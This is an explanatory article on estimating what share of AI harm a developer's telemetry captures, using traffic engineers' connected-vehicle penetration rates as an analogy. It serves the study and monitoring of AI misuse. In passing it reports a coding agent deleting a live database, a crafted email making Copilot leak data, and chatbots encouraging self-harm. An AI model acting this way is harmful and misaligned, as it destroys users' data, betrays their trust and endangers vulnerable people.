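# Measuring how much AI harm a developer's telemetry captures

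## Why a count of recorded harm is not a count of harm

Telemetry is the data that a deployed AI system automatically sends back to its developer, including usage logs and the flags that software or reviewers raise on them. When a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) marks a chat as a request for help with fraud, the chat log and the mark are both telemetry. Developers use these records to ban accounts and fix faults, and some publish the totals.

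Those totals cover only the harm that a person or a program noticed. Estimating the total amount of harm from them requires the capture rate, which is the share of all harm events in a stated population and period that telemetry records as harm events. If a model helped with 200 frauds in March and the developer's systems flagged 30 of them as fraud, the capture rate for fraud in March was 15%. Even if the logs contain a fraudulent conversation in full, it does not count as captured unless a person or program marked it as fraud.

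Published totals are hard to interpret without knowing what share of harm the developer detects. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reported 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025 and 11.4 million for January to June 2026, almost eight times as many (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). The increase could reflect more abuse, better detection, stricter enforcement, more users, or any combination of these. The totals also include accounts banned for breaking the terms of service or the rules on supported regions, so a ban need not mean harm, and one banned account may represent a single bad request or hundreds. The source web page has no figure for undetected abuse.

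### What counts as one event

A harm event is one occurrence of the incident, misuse or failure that someone wants to measure, under a written definition. For example, the definition could be "An AI agent deletes a user's data without permission, and the user loses it." Whoever writes the definition has to decide whether an event counts only if harm happened.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public records about AI agents (systems that act through software tools), explicitly distinguishes realized harm from demonstrated capability. In July 2025 a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, which the registry classifies as realized harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. The registry classifies this as a demonstrated capability because nobody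 documented a harmed customer. Of the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 81 involved realized harm, so counting all 336 as harm events would inflate the total about fourfold.

A count of harm also needs a fixed unit. Kumar and colleagues give a whole attack campaign one record, however many victims it had. Meta's *Content actioned* (2024), which explains how the company counts its enforcement on Facebook and Instagram, counts each piece of content separately, so removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five. Meta illustrates the trouble this can cause with a spam attack in which 10 million posts carry the same malicious link. Once Meta finds the link, it removes all the posts and the count rises by 10 million, mostly because the spam was easy to detect. A count of attacks would rise by one. Either unit is defensible, but a capture rate for posts cannot be used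 to correct a count of attacks.

### From the count to the total

With a definition in hand, one identity connects the record to the amount of harm:

**confirmed harm events in telemetry = all harm events × capture rate**

"Confirmed" means that a reviewer has checked the flag and found that a real harm event occurred. Suppose a developer has 50 confirmed events for a month. If the capture rate was 50%, there were 100 harm events that month, and if it was 10%, there were 500. The developer can't tell which from the 50 records alone.

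A developer can estimate total harm by dividing the recorded count by the capture rate, but an error in the rate changes the estimate more when the rate is low. With 50 recorded events, mistaking a rate of 50% for 51% changes the estimated total from 100 to 98, while mistaking 1% for 2% changes it from 5,000 to 2,500. A developer that captures little of the harm therefore needs a more precise estimate of its capture rate, but has fewer captured events to base it on.

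Lists that outsiders compile have the same gap. The Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which cites these counts, treats them as severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and reporting laws set high thresholds. That is very likely right, but it doesn't establish the true total, which for 2025 could be 700 or 70,000. Medicine has long had the same problem. The FDA, the US drug regulator, warns that its database of reported side effects cannot be used to calculate how often side effects occur, because the agency does not receive a report for every one.

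### Missed harm and false alarms

Telemetry can miss harm, which lowers the capture rate. It can also flag harmless events, which lowers precision, the share of flags that reviewers confirm as harm events. If the 50 confirmed events came from 1,000 flags, precision was 5%.

Both shares have the same numerator, the real harm events that telemetry flagged. Precision divides it by everything flagged, the capture rate by everything harmful. Other fields have their own names for them. The CDC, the US public health agency, in its 2001 guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance, uses "sensitivity" for the capture rate and "predictive value positive" for precision; machine-learning researchers usually call the capture rate "recall". Together they turn a raw number of flags into a total:

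**all harm events = flags × precision ÷ capture rate**

With 1,000 flags, 5% precision and a 10% capture rate, that gives 500.

Precision is much the easier of the two to measure, because a developer holds all of its own flags and can review a random sample of them. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers label a sample of the items that Meta acted on, sometimes with two people to an item and a third to break ties. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts the precision of the company's removals above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Appeals are a weaker guide, because they leave out wrongly banned people who never appealed. Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, and received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans in the following half-year.

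Precision does not measure the capture rate. A system that flagged one blatant violation a year and missed everything else would have perfect precision. Measuring capture requires finding the harm that telemetry did not flag, which is scattered through an enormous amount of ordinary use.

The two shares also trade off against each other. OpenAI explains in a footnote to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful fraction of unsafe conversations, and compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose a test for such a disease catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and the test finds 99 of them but also flags 9,999 healthy people. The capture rate is 99% and the precision is about 1%. A stricter test would raise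 fewer false alarms but miss more of the sick. A developer can therefore change its number of flags a great deal by moving a threshold, without any change in the amount of harm.

Some published percentages look like capture rates but measure something else. By 2021, over 97% of the hate speech that Facebook removed had been found by its software before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. The denominator of this "proactive rate" is removed content, so the rate excludes posts that neither software nor users caught. If software finds 97 posts, users report 3 and another 900 stay up unnoticed, the proactive rate is 97%, but Facebook has caught only 10% of the hate speech. Facebook (2021) conceded that the rate does not show what its systems miss, and preferred prevalence, which estimates how much violating content people see.

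### Measuring the share at a few points

Traffic engineers have a workable solution to a similar problem. Commercial and manufacturer datasets record trips by connected vehicles, which transmit their position and other data, but miss most vehicles on the road. A count station, a fixed sensor in or beside the road, counts every vehicle that passes, but only at that point. Engineers divide the number of connected vehicles recorded there by the station's total to get the penetration rate, which is the share of passing vehicles that the dataset includes. At 46 stations in New Jersey, this rate averaged between 2.4% and 4.5% in daytime, according to *Assessing Connected Vehicle Data Coverage on New Jersey Roadways* (2022).

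The share of AI harm that telemetry captures can be estimated from a ground-truth sample, which is a set of verified harm events found by a method that does not depend on whether telemetry recorded them. For instance, a bank's investigators might use customers' complaints to confirm 40 frauds in which the criminal used a particular chatbot, without the developer's help. If the developer's telemetry had recorded 4 of the 40 as fraud, the estimated capture rate would be 10%.

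Samples like that are scarce. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US standards agency NIST, lists a lack of high-quality ground-truth data among the barriers to monitoring. A workshop participant complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Press reports are a doubtful substitute for ground-truth data, since journalists favour some harms over others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 reported AI incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as emotional dependency rarely produce a single event that anyone could report.

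Because some harms are much easier to record than others, one overall capture rate can mislead. A stratum is a subgroup, such as one product or one severity level, whose capture rate is estimated separately. In traffic work, road types serve as strata. *Framework for Highway Traffic Profiling using Connected Vehicle Data* (2022) cites a comparison at 24 Indiana locations that found a penetration rate of 4.3% on interstates and 5.0% on other roads. The gap between AI products could be far wider. Suppose 40 of the 50 confirmed events came from a developer's own chat app, where the capture rate is 80%, and 10 came from other companies' products built on the same model, where it is 10%. The app then had 50 harm events and the other products had 100, for a total of 150. Applying the app's 80% rate to all 50 confirmed events would give a total of about 63.

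Any estimate from a sample also depends partly on chance. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of many repeated samples. Smaller samples give wider ranges.

For the bank's 4 frauds out of 40, a standard formula gives an interval of roughly 4% to 23%, so the developer's 50 confirmed events would imply a total of about 220 to 1,250. That interval accounts only for chance, not for a sample skewed towards certain kinds of harm from the start. Kumar and colleagues are careful about this limit. They found 81 harmful records out of 336, or 24%, with an interval of 20% to 29%, and they present that figure as a description of what people chose to disclose, not as evidence of how often agents fail.

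### Level, trend and trend per use

People who ask about AI harm may want to know how much there is, whether it is rising, or whether it is rising relative to use. The last question requires a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use that could have led to harm, such as the number of conversations, agent runs or miles driven. The three questions require different assumptions, and records too poor to answer one may be good enough for another.

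| Question | Calculation | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm is there? | Confirmed events ÷ capture rate | The capture rate is known for that population and period |
| Is harm rising? | Confirmed events in the later period ÷ those in the earlier one | The capture rate stayed the same, or its change is known |
| Is harm per use rising? | The same comparison, after dividing each period's events by its exposure | As for the trend, and exposure is measured the same way in both periods |

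Suppose confirmed events rise from 50 in one year to 100 in the next. If the capture rate held at 10%, harm doubled from 500 events to 1,000. If a new classifier raised the capture rate from 10% to 20%, there were 500 events in both years and only the detection changed. A steady capture rate cancels out of the comparison even if it is unknown, which is why the CDC accepts that a surveillance system with low sensitivity can still track a trend. But a steady rate is hard to maintain, and the CDC warns that heightened awareness of a disease or a new diagnostic test can change sensitivity. New classifiers and press attention could easily change the capture rate for AI harm in the same way.

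For example, Facebook's removals of hateful content fell to 3.4 million pieces in early 2025, after Meta had stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations. This was the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) described the prevalence of violating content as largely unchanged for most problem areas, and the Engadget headline refers to increases in two of them, yet the removal count alone would have looked like a large improvement.

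Dividing by exposure can also reverse an answer. If harm doubles from 500 events to 1,000 while conversations grow from 10 million to 40 million, harm per conversation has halved, though twice as many people may have been hurt. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, estimate that in chatbot conversations about self-harm, harmful responses rose in total between 2024 and 2025 but fell per conversation. The exposure must also come from the same use as the harm. If a developer divided the harm events in its chat app by the traffic of all its products, the app would appear safer whenever another product gained users.

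## How traffic counters measure the coverage of connected vehicles

Calculating a penetration rate requires two counts, the total number of vehicles and the number of connected vehicles. State transport departments already have the total, because they run count stations all year round to collect what the Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2022) calls "highly accurate continuous volume data". Counting the connected vehicles takes more effort, because engineers have to pick them out of a very large file of GPS positions.

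*Estimation of Connected Vehicle Penetration Rate on Indiana Roadways* (Hunter, Mathew, Cox and colleagues, 2021) makes this measurement and gives enough detail for a reader to repeat the calculations.

### From GPS points to a percentage

Each car in the Indiana dataset reported its position, speed and heading every three seconds, along with an anonymous identifier for the trip. The researchers drew a quarter-mile boundary, called a geofence, around each count station and pulled out the GPS points inside it. A car going 70 miles an hour crosses a quarter of a mile in about 13 seconds and leaves four or five points, so the researchers counted distinct trip identifiers instead of points.

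The boundary around a counting station must enclose only the road its sensor counts. *Assessing Connected Vehicle Data Coverage on New Jersey Roadways* used boxes reaching about 100 metres either side of each station, checked by hand to ensure that no overpass, underpass or frontage road ran through them. Otherwise, a connected car on a bridge above the station would be included in the connected count without crossing the sensor.

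The next step is to sort both counts by hour and direction. Indiana's stations use wire loops buried in the road, which register each vehicle that passes over them and report totals every 15 minutes. The researchers added these into hourly totals and compared them with the number of connected trips heading the same way.

The New Jersey team dropped an hour if the station reported no count, if it counted fewer than 50 vehicles, or if a two-way station reported only one direction, which suggested that a sensor was offline. This removed 3,206 hourly records and left 52,496. The team set the 50-vehicle minimum because, at 50 vehicles, a single connected car moves the rate by two percentage points. As a result, the rates don't cover the emptiest hours of the night.

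What remains is a division, with both counts taken at the same place, in the same direction and over the same period:

**penetration rate = distinct connected-vehicle trips ÷ all vehicles counted**

On Wednesday 15 January 2020, a station on the outer loop of I-465, the ring road around Indianapolis, counted 42,467 vehicles. The dataset had 3,382 connected trips past the same spot, so the penetration rate for the day was 7.96%.

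### Why the counts are added before dividing

The rate at that station varied widely within the day. Between 1 and 2 am it was 2.65% (13 connected vehicles out of 491), and between 6 and 7 am it was 31.76% (209 out of 658). The average of the 24 hourly rates is about 8.8%, which is higher than 7.96%.

Only the lower figure recovers the traffic. Dividing 3,382 by 7.96% gives back the 42,467 vehicles that the station counted, while dividing by 8.8% gives about 38,400, some 4,000 too few. The trouble with the simple average is that every hour gets the same weight, however empty the road was. The two hours from 5 to 7 am had the highest rates of the day and only 2.5% of its traffic, but they make up a twelfth of the average. Hunter and colleagues add up the counts first so that a few extreme hours can't do this. Adding first amounts to weighting each hour by its traffic:

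**daily rate = sum over all hours of (hour's share of the day's traffic × hour's rate)**

The daily rate is correct for estimating the day's total but can be badly wrong for a single hour. Between 6 and 7 am, 209 connected vehicles passed. Using the daily rate to estimate all traffic in that hour gives about 2,600 vehicles, four times the number the station counted.

The dawn spike may come from a one-hour clock offset between the two datasets. Connected trips peaked in the hours beginning at 7 am and 5 pm, whereas the station's counts peaked in the hours beginning at 9 am and 6 pm. Pairing each hour of connected trips with the following hour of station counts narrows the range of hourly rates to between 3.9% and 14.0%. A one-hour offset would produce a spike at dawn because the station's count more than doubled from one hour to the next at that time. Hunter and colleagues do not mention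 an offset, and the mismatch may have another cause. An offset would barely change the daily rate, because only the sparse traffic around midnight would be assigned to the wrong day.

### What the state studies found

The Indiana study covered 24 stations, 13 on interstates and 11 on other roads, on one Wednesday and one Saturday in each of January, August and September 2020. Monthly rates of connected vehicles ranged from 3.01% to 9.78%, with a mean of 4.7%. The researchers added counts within each station before dividing, but averaged the rates across stations. A station on US 41 with about 3,200 vehicles a day therefore counts as much toward the mean as one on I-69 with 115,000. The 4.7% describes a typical station rather than the connected share of all the traffic they counted.

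Hunter's master's thesis, *An Assessment of Connected Vehicle Data*, then applied the same method to 11 states, comparing 70 million connected-vehicle records with 1.7 billion vehicles counted at 381 stations. The average share of counted vehicles that were connected was 3.8% in August 2020 and 3.9% in August 2021, but the share varied widely between stations. In August 2021 it ranged from 1.6% in Indiana to 10.0% in Wisconsin on interstates, and from 2.1% in Minnesota to 18.0% in Wisconsin on other roads. Estimating traffic from the 3.9% average would have given less than half the actual traffic at the Indiana station and more than four times the actual traffic at the Wisconsin station with the 18.0% share.

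The researchers followed 46 stations in New Jersey for two months in spring 2021 and measured how closely the count of connected vehicles tracked the total count from hour to hour. They used r², the share of the variation in one count that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. An r² of 1 would mean that the hourly counts, plotted against each other, all fell exactly on a straight line.

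| Road class | Stations | Mean hourly rate | r² | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interstates | 8 | 2.55% | 0.949 | 2,913 |
| Other freeways and expressways | 12 | 2.31% | 0.829 | 2,329 |
| Principal arterials | 20 | 3.25% | 0.836 | 853 |
| Minor arterials | 6 | 4.39% | 0.571 | 282 |

The minor arterials, the smallest roads in the study, have the highest rate and the worst fit. Small numbers explain much of this. In an average hour, only about 12 of the 282 vehicles on a minor arterial are connected, so three more or fewer by chance would shift the rate by a percentage point. An interstate has about 74 connected vehicles in an average hour. The rate reached 36.7% in one hour on a principal arterial but never went much above 5.7% on an interstate.

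Chance explains only part of the variation in the hourly rate. If connected cars were mixed into interstate traffic at random, the rate at that average volume would have a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the mean) of about 0.3 percentage points. The measured standard deviation was 0.76 points. Some of the excess comes from hours with less traffic than average, but the underlying rate also differs between stations and times of day.

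These differences arise partly because the dataset leaves out some kinds of vehicle. Hunter and colleagues suspected that theirs lacked commercial vehicles, and that the rate varied because the share of trucks on the road changed by the hour. Two years later, Sakhare, Desai and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Connected Vehicle-Centric Dashboards for TMC of the Future*. They added truck data to the car data and compared both with a week of counts from 40 Indiana stations in May 2022. Between 2 and 3 am, combination trucks (tractors pulling trailers) made up 42% of interstate traffic. With cars alone, the hourly rate on interstates ranged from 2.8% in the small hours to 5.6% in the late afternoon. With trucks included, it stayed between 5.8% and 6.7% all day.

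The guess about the hours was largely right. Hunter and colleagues had also thought that missing trucks might explain why interstates had lower rates than other roads. The 2022 data supported this less well, because the cars-only averages were 4.62% on interstates and 4.64% elsewhere, which left no gap to explain. The interstates as a group also had no spike at dawn. Their cars-only rate for the hour from 6 am was 4.1%, so the 31.76% on I-465 looks even more like a local quirk or an error.

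### Using a rate where there is no counter

Engineers measure penetration rates mainly to estimate traffic on roads without a counter, where they scale up the connected count using a rate measured elsewhere. In a trial covering six southern states, TETC (2021), a coalition of transport agencies, used such multipliers to test whether data from connected vehicles could be used to track hurricane evacuation traffic in near real time. It called the multipliers "uplift factors" and calibrated them on the states' own counters.

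The share of vehicles that are connected varies by road, so it is hard to know which rate to use. At a station on State Road 9 near Anderson, Indiana, the rate was 9.78% in January 2020. Traffic there averages 15,529 vehicles a day, of which about 1,520 would be connected at that rate. An analyst who had no counter there and used the statewide average of 4.7% would divide 1,520 by 0.047 and estimate about 32,300 vehicles a day, just over twice the actual number. On US 20, where the January rate was 3.10%, using the statewide average would underestimate traffic by a third.

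Hunter and colleagues think a car plant is responsible for the high rate on State Road 9. The plant is less than a mile and a half from the road, though 30 miles from the station, and its owner's cars supply a significant part of the dataset. They rule out traffic volume as a major factor because this station's volume is the median for the non-interstate roads. The plant is a plausible explanation, but they did not test it, for instance by checking whether that manufacturer's cars were unusually common at the station. Whatever the cause, an analyst with only the GPS data would have had no warning that the statewide rate was wrong here.

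*Empirical Study of Connected Vehicle Data and Its Application to Traffic Measurement* (Porter, 2022) examines whether a coverage rate measured at one place applies at another. Using California's freeway sensors, it calculates connected vehicles as a share of all vehicles in 15-minute intervals on San Francisco freeways over about six months. The rates rose and fell together at neighbouring points on the same freeway in the same direction. The correlation was weaker past a major interchange, and there was no significant correlation between opposite directions of the same road. Total traffic, however, was strongly correlated across all these places. Two roads can therefore have very similar traffic but quite different coverage, so similar traffic is not a sound basis for applying one road's rate to another.

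Porter also tested how long a temporary counter needs to run. He calculated a rate from a short survey, used it to turn later connected-vehicle counts into traffic estimates, and compared those estimates with the sensor counts on weekdays between 6 am and 9 pm. One day was too short. A one-week survey predicted months of traffic well on the San Francisco freeways, but less well on a set of ordinary main roads in Los Angeles. A single average rate worked very well on the Los Angeles roads, apparently because the rates there barely changed from place to place or through the working day.

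Porter got the best results, a typical error below 10%, by using each location's average rate for the time of day and smoothing the estimates over an hour on either side. This somewhat understates the error to expect on new data, because he calculated both the averages and the smoothing weights from the same data he was trying to predict. The smoothing also uses data from an hour ahead, so it can't be done in real time.

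One day of data is not enough, partly because many of the same connected cars return each day. Porter found a strong daily pattern in the rates and attributes it to the same cars making the same journeys. His example is a quiet road with about 100 vehicles an hour, including two regular connected cars. If one of the two drivers doesn't travel on Wednesdays, the Wednesday rate drops by a percentage point. If five days have 3,000 connected trips each and many of the drivers are the same people, a formula that treats all 15,000 trips as independent observations will also give a confidence interval that is too narrow.

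### How uncertain a borrowed rate is

The 7.96% rate for the I-465 station on 15 January has almost no sampling error, because the counter was meant to count every vehicle. Barring faults, it is the rate for that place and day. It is less certain as an estimate for other places or days.

*Uncertainty Estimation of Connected Vehicle Penetration Rate* (2023) describes a common approach, which treats the rates at roads with counters as draws from one distribution. The distribution's mean is the best guess for a road without a counter, and its spread measures the uncertainty. This assumes that the rates on all roads in the network are independent draws from the same distribution, which may fail where land use differs, as with the plant near State Road 9. Researchers in Hong Kong tried to predict the rate from land use instead, but a model fitted to one city's data does not readily transfer to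 another.

Even a correct average rate, meaning the average share of vehicles that are connected, can give a wrong total, because the calculation divides by the rate. Suppose half the roads in a county have a rate of 3% and half have 6%, and a road has 100 connected vehicles. It carries either 3,333 or 1,667 vehicles in total, which averages 2,500. Dividing 100 by the mean rate of 4.5% gives only 2,222. The gap grows as the rates vary more, so an analyst who uses only the average will tend to underestimate the traffic on such roads.

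Wong, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *On the estimation of connected vehicle penetration rate*, found a way to do without the counter altogether, using queues at traffic lights. If a connected car stops fourth in line, three other vehicles must be in front of it, whether or not they transmit anything. Its distance from the stop line, divided by the average length of road that a stopped vehicle takes up, gives its place in the queue. The estimate for one queue with at least two connected vehicles is

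**(connected vehicles in the queue − 1) ÷ (position of the last connected vehicle − 1)**

The last connected vehicle is left out of both numbers because it was chosen for being connected, and including it would push the estimate up. If six vehicles are waiting, two of them connected, and the second connected vehicle is fourth in line, the estimate is (2 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or one third, which in this example equals the true share. Separate rules cover queues with one connected vehicle or none. Averaging over many queues gives an unbiased rate if connected and other vehicles are well mixed.

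An estimate from a single queue is imprecise. With 30 vehicles waiting and a true rate of 50%, the variance calculated in *Uncertainty Estimation of Connected Vehicle Penetration Rate* implies a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points. The method also needs traffic lights, so it doesn't work on freeways. It works only because unconnected cars take up space in the queue, which makes it possible to estimate their number from the connected ones.

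### What makes a counter good ground truth

A loop in the road counts a car whether or not the car transmits data. A vehicle's chance of being counted is therefore independent of its chance of appearing in the connected-vehicle dataset. If the loops detected only newer cars, most of which are connected, the measured coverage rate would be far too high.

The two sources also count nearly the same thing, one vehicle passing one point. The rubber tubes that agencies lay across roads for temporary counts, however, register axles, so analysts have to convert axles into vehicles before dividing one count by the other (Bureau of Transportation Statistics, *Probe Data and Transportation Statistics*, 2026). In the connected-vehicle data, a trip identifier lasts from when the engine is switched on until it is switched off, so a driver who stopped and restarted inside the boundary would count twice.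 The New Jersey researchers assumed that this was rare enough to ignore.

Finally, a working station's total includes every connected vehicle that passes it, so researchers can calculate the coverage rate by dividing the connected count by that total. With two separate lists of harm events, they would have to match individual records. The rate is also a crude check on the data, since a rate above 100% would prove that one of the counts was wrong.

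These measurements apply only at the counting stations. Loops are expensive to install and maintain, and Porter notes that agencies generally reserve them for selected locations, so the stations are not a random sample of roads. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics cites a survey of more than 50 staff at metropolitan planning organisations, which plan transport for US urban areas. Respondents' main complaints about commercial location data included underdeveloped methods for checking it against ground truth. They also worried about poor coverage of roads with little traffic, which are the least likely to have a permanent counter.

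### When the counter is wrong

Traffic counters also fail. The Indiana study could have reported 72 monthly rates (24 stations over three months), but 17 are blank because the state had no counts for the chosen days, and five more are based on a single day of counts. According to FHWA, more than 95% of Virginia's 600-plus traffic monitoring sites produce usable data, so a couple of dozen may not.

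A sensor that misses some vehicles but keeps reporting does more damage than a blank in the data, which everyone can see. If a station misses one vehicle in ten, a true penetration rate of 5% comes out as 5.6%, and anyone who uses that rate to estimate traffic elsewhere will get a figure that is a tenth too low.

The I-465 station may be an example of this. On the Wednesday in January, it counted 59,927 vehicles on the inner loop, 41% more than on the outer loop, and the difference was again 41% on the Saturday. But on both days there were slightly fewer connected trips on the inner loop than on the outer loop. Opposite directions of a road usually have similar average traffic, as Porter observed in San Francisco. A dead sensor in one lane of the outer loop would fit these numbers, but so would a real imbalance in traffic combined with a real difference in coverage. If the outer loop carried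 as many vehicles as the inner loop that Wednesday, its penetration rate was about 5.6%, not 7.96%.

Some systems fill gaps with estimates, which makes faults harder to spot. California's freeway database replaces missing or bad readings with values calculated from working detectors and past data. Porter wanted measured counts for his denominator, so he kept only the intervals in which at least 80% of the readings were actual measurements. The federal *Traffic Monitoring Guide* (2001) discourages filling gaps by judgement because doing so has unknown effects and often biases the results. The National Academies' *Guide on Methods for Assigning Counts to Adjustment Factor Groups* (2024) uses "calculate" for a road's average daily traffic when a station has no missing data and "estimate" when it has gaps.

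### Whose cars are in the data

Even when a counter accurately measures how much of the traffic a dataset covers, the covered vehicles may not be representative. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *BTS Transportation Probe Data Guide* reports that only one known vehicle maker supplies detailed connected-vehicle data to outside vendors, agencies and researchers. Other makers of connected cars keep their data or sell it only through an exclusive partner. Porter's San Francisco data came mostly from four General Motors brands, and none of the vehicles whose model year he knew was older than 2015. Such data overrepresents regions where people like those brands or buy newer cars.

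The data mostly covers passenger vehicles, although Indiana also obtained truck records. Trips by the same car are not linked, because each trip gets a new identifier when the driver starts the car. This protects drivers' privacy, but Porter could not follow individual cars from day to day and had to infer from the regular pattern in the rates that the same cars kept returning. When a single manufacturer supplies the data, the penetration rate also depends on that company's commercial decisions. If it stopped sharing its detailed data, the rate would fall to zero even though the same cars were still driving past the counters.

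## What AI developers' telemetry records and where harm drops out

AI harm has no standard unit, so measuring a developer's capture rate starts with a written definition of what counts as a harmful event. The next step is to work out how those events reach the developer's records or fail to.

### Writing the definition

Mengesha and colleagues offer a template with four blanks: who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, the harm itself, and the period. In their worked example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots, and the exposure is the user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The measure is the number of these conversations per calendar year in which the chatbot encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

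This definition counts conversations with bad replies. If a chatbot changes the subject when a user mentions suicide, that conversation adds one to the total even if the user is safe. A user who comes to harm after a hundred such conversations adds a hundred. Counting injured people requires a different definition, which the template allows. The choice affects what telemetry can capture, because a developer's logs contain replies but seldom record injuries.

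Counting conversations instead of incidents can change a total by a factor of thousands. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports, and found 12 entries for 2025 that fitted their definition. The model estimated that those entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Almost all of these came from two entries that described whole populations instead of single cases. One of the two relied on OpenAI's own statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so it can't serve as an independent check on OpenAI's telemetry.

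A definition also has to specify the AI's role. In Kumar and colleagues' 487 records, an agent itself acted in 380, the AI was the target in 69, and a person acted on the AI's output in 36. Real harm followed in 31 of those 36, compared with 124 of the 380, so a definition limited to what agents do would leave out a small group of records in which harm was very common.

Developers also need a rule for counting repeats. Kumar and colleagues started with 602 candidate records and removed 115 by merging duplicates. Chat logs need a similar rule because a fraudster who asks for one scam letter in five separate chats could be counted as one event or five.

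### From harm event to confirmed record

An event has to get through four stages before it counts as captured. The use must happen on a system that the developer can see, and the developer must keep the log. A classifier or a user's report must then flag the event, and a reviewer must confirm that it meets the definition. Suppose that 10,000 frauds in a year meet the definition:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Frauds left |
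|---|---|---|
| All frauds | – | 10,000 |
| On a system the developer can see | 70% | 7,000 |
| Log kept | 90% | 6,300 |
| Flagged | 50% | 3,150 |
| Confirmed by a reviewer | 90% | 2,835 |

**capture rate = visible × retained × flagged × confirmed = 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 28%**

Each rate applies only to the events that got through the previous stage, so multiplying by a rate measured on other events can give the wrong product. Suppose a classifier flags 80% of frauds in English and 20% of those in other languages, and half of all frauds are in English. It would flag 50% of all frauds. But if 90% of the frauds in the retained logs are in English, the correct rate for the flagging stage is 74%.

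A developer that studies only its own logs can measure flagging and confirmation, but not the earlier steps. In the example, it would find that it had confirmed 2,835 of the 6,300 frauds in its logs, or 45%, but it would not count the other 3,700, which aren't in the logs. A better classifier wouldn't help with those. Even if it flagged every fraud in the logs, the capture rate would rise only to about 57%.

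The 90% at the review stage falls only when a reviewer dismisses a real harm event, so it is not precision. Some wrong dismissals are hard to avoid if the definition of harm calls for judgement. When OpenAI asked clinicians to rate chatbot replies in sensitive conversations, the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Harm that leaves no trace in the chat

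A log may contain the scam letter a model drafted, but usually not the victim's bank transfer. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to study usage. A model reads conversations and sorts them into groups, and analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of the chats. According to the paper, one of the tool's fundamental limits is that it covers only conversations, not what people go on to do.

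In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to look for the consequences in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They studied "disempowerment", by which they mean that a chat leaves someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that don't fit their own values. They mostly measured the potential for this, but they also searched for signs that it had happened, such as a user who sent a message the AI had drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

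About 270 conversations (0.018%) showed signs that a user had acted against their own values, and about 720 (0.048%) showed signs that a user had taken on distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues think these are probably lower bounds. Users may never realise that a chatbot misled them, and those who do have little reason to go back and tell it.

The capture rate can fall sharply if reviewers require evidence of harm in the chat itself. In the fraud example, suppose the definition requires that a victim lost money, but only one in five flagged chats contains any sign of a loss. If reviewers require that sign, the confirmation rate drops from 90% to 18% and the capture rate from 28% to about 6%.

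One way around this is to define the event as something the log does contain, such as a bad reply. The capture rate is then easier to measure, but it applies to bad replies rather than to harm. Estimating how many people were harmed still requires evidence from outside the chat.

Some misuse is also invisible in any single conversation. Tamkin and colleagues report a large group of chats in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual chat broke Anthropic's rules, and investigators recognised the coordinated abuse only by looking at the whole group. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single transcripts, so dependence that builds up over months of short chats would be largely missing from their figures.

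### Use outside the developer's records

If someone downloads a model and runs it on their own computer, the developer ordinarily receives no logs, so its telemetry captures none of the resulting harm, however good its classifiers are. This harm belongs in an estimate of all harm done with the company's models, but not in an estimate of harm done through its chat app.

Some business customers have agreements under which the developer doesn't retain their data. A filter that runs while the model is answering could still flag an exchange, but a reviewer would have nothing to read afterwards unless the agreement lets the developer keep flagged exchanges. Tamkin and colleagues note that even Anthropic's internal safety investigations exclude certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

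When another company builds a product on a model, the developer may process every request, but users complain to the company whose name is on the product, and that company may be the only one that knows the user's age or what happened next. Detection can also depend on who runs the service. Anthropic says it detects child sexual abuse material on its first-party services, which leaves open whether that material is detected when another company hosts the model.

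Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes extortionists who stole AI access keys during their break-ins and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The provider would have recorded that activity under a legitimate customer's account.

Malicious users spread their work across several companies' tools. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes how a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT also tried to make videos with other companies' AI and posted them on YouTube. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says that threat activity is seldom confined to one platform and mentions a Chinese operator who used more than one AI model. If a whole campaign counts as one event, two developers may each hold part of the evidence, and neither part may be enough for a reviewer to confirm anything.

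### OpenAI's figures on suicide and distress

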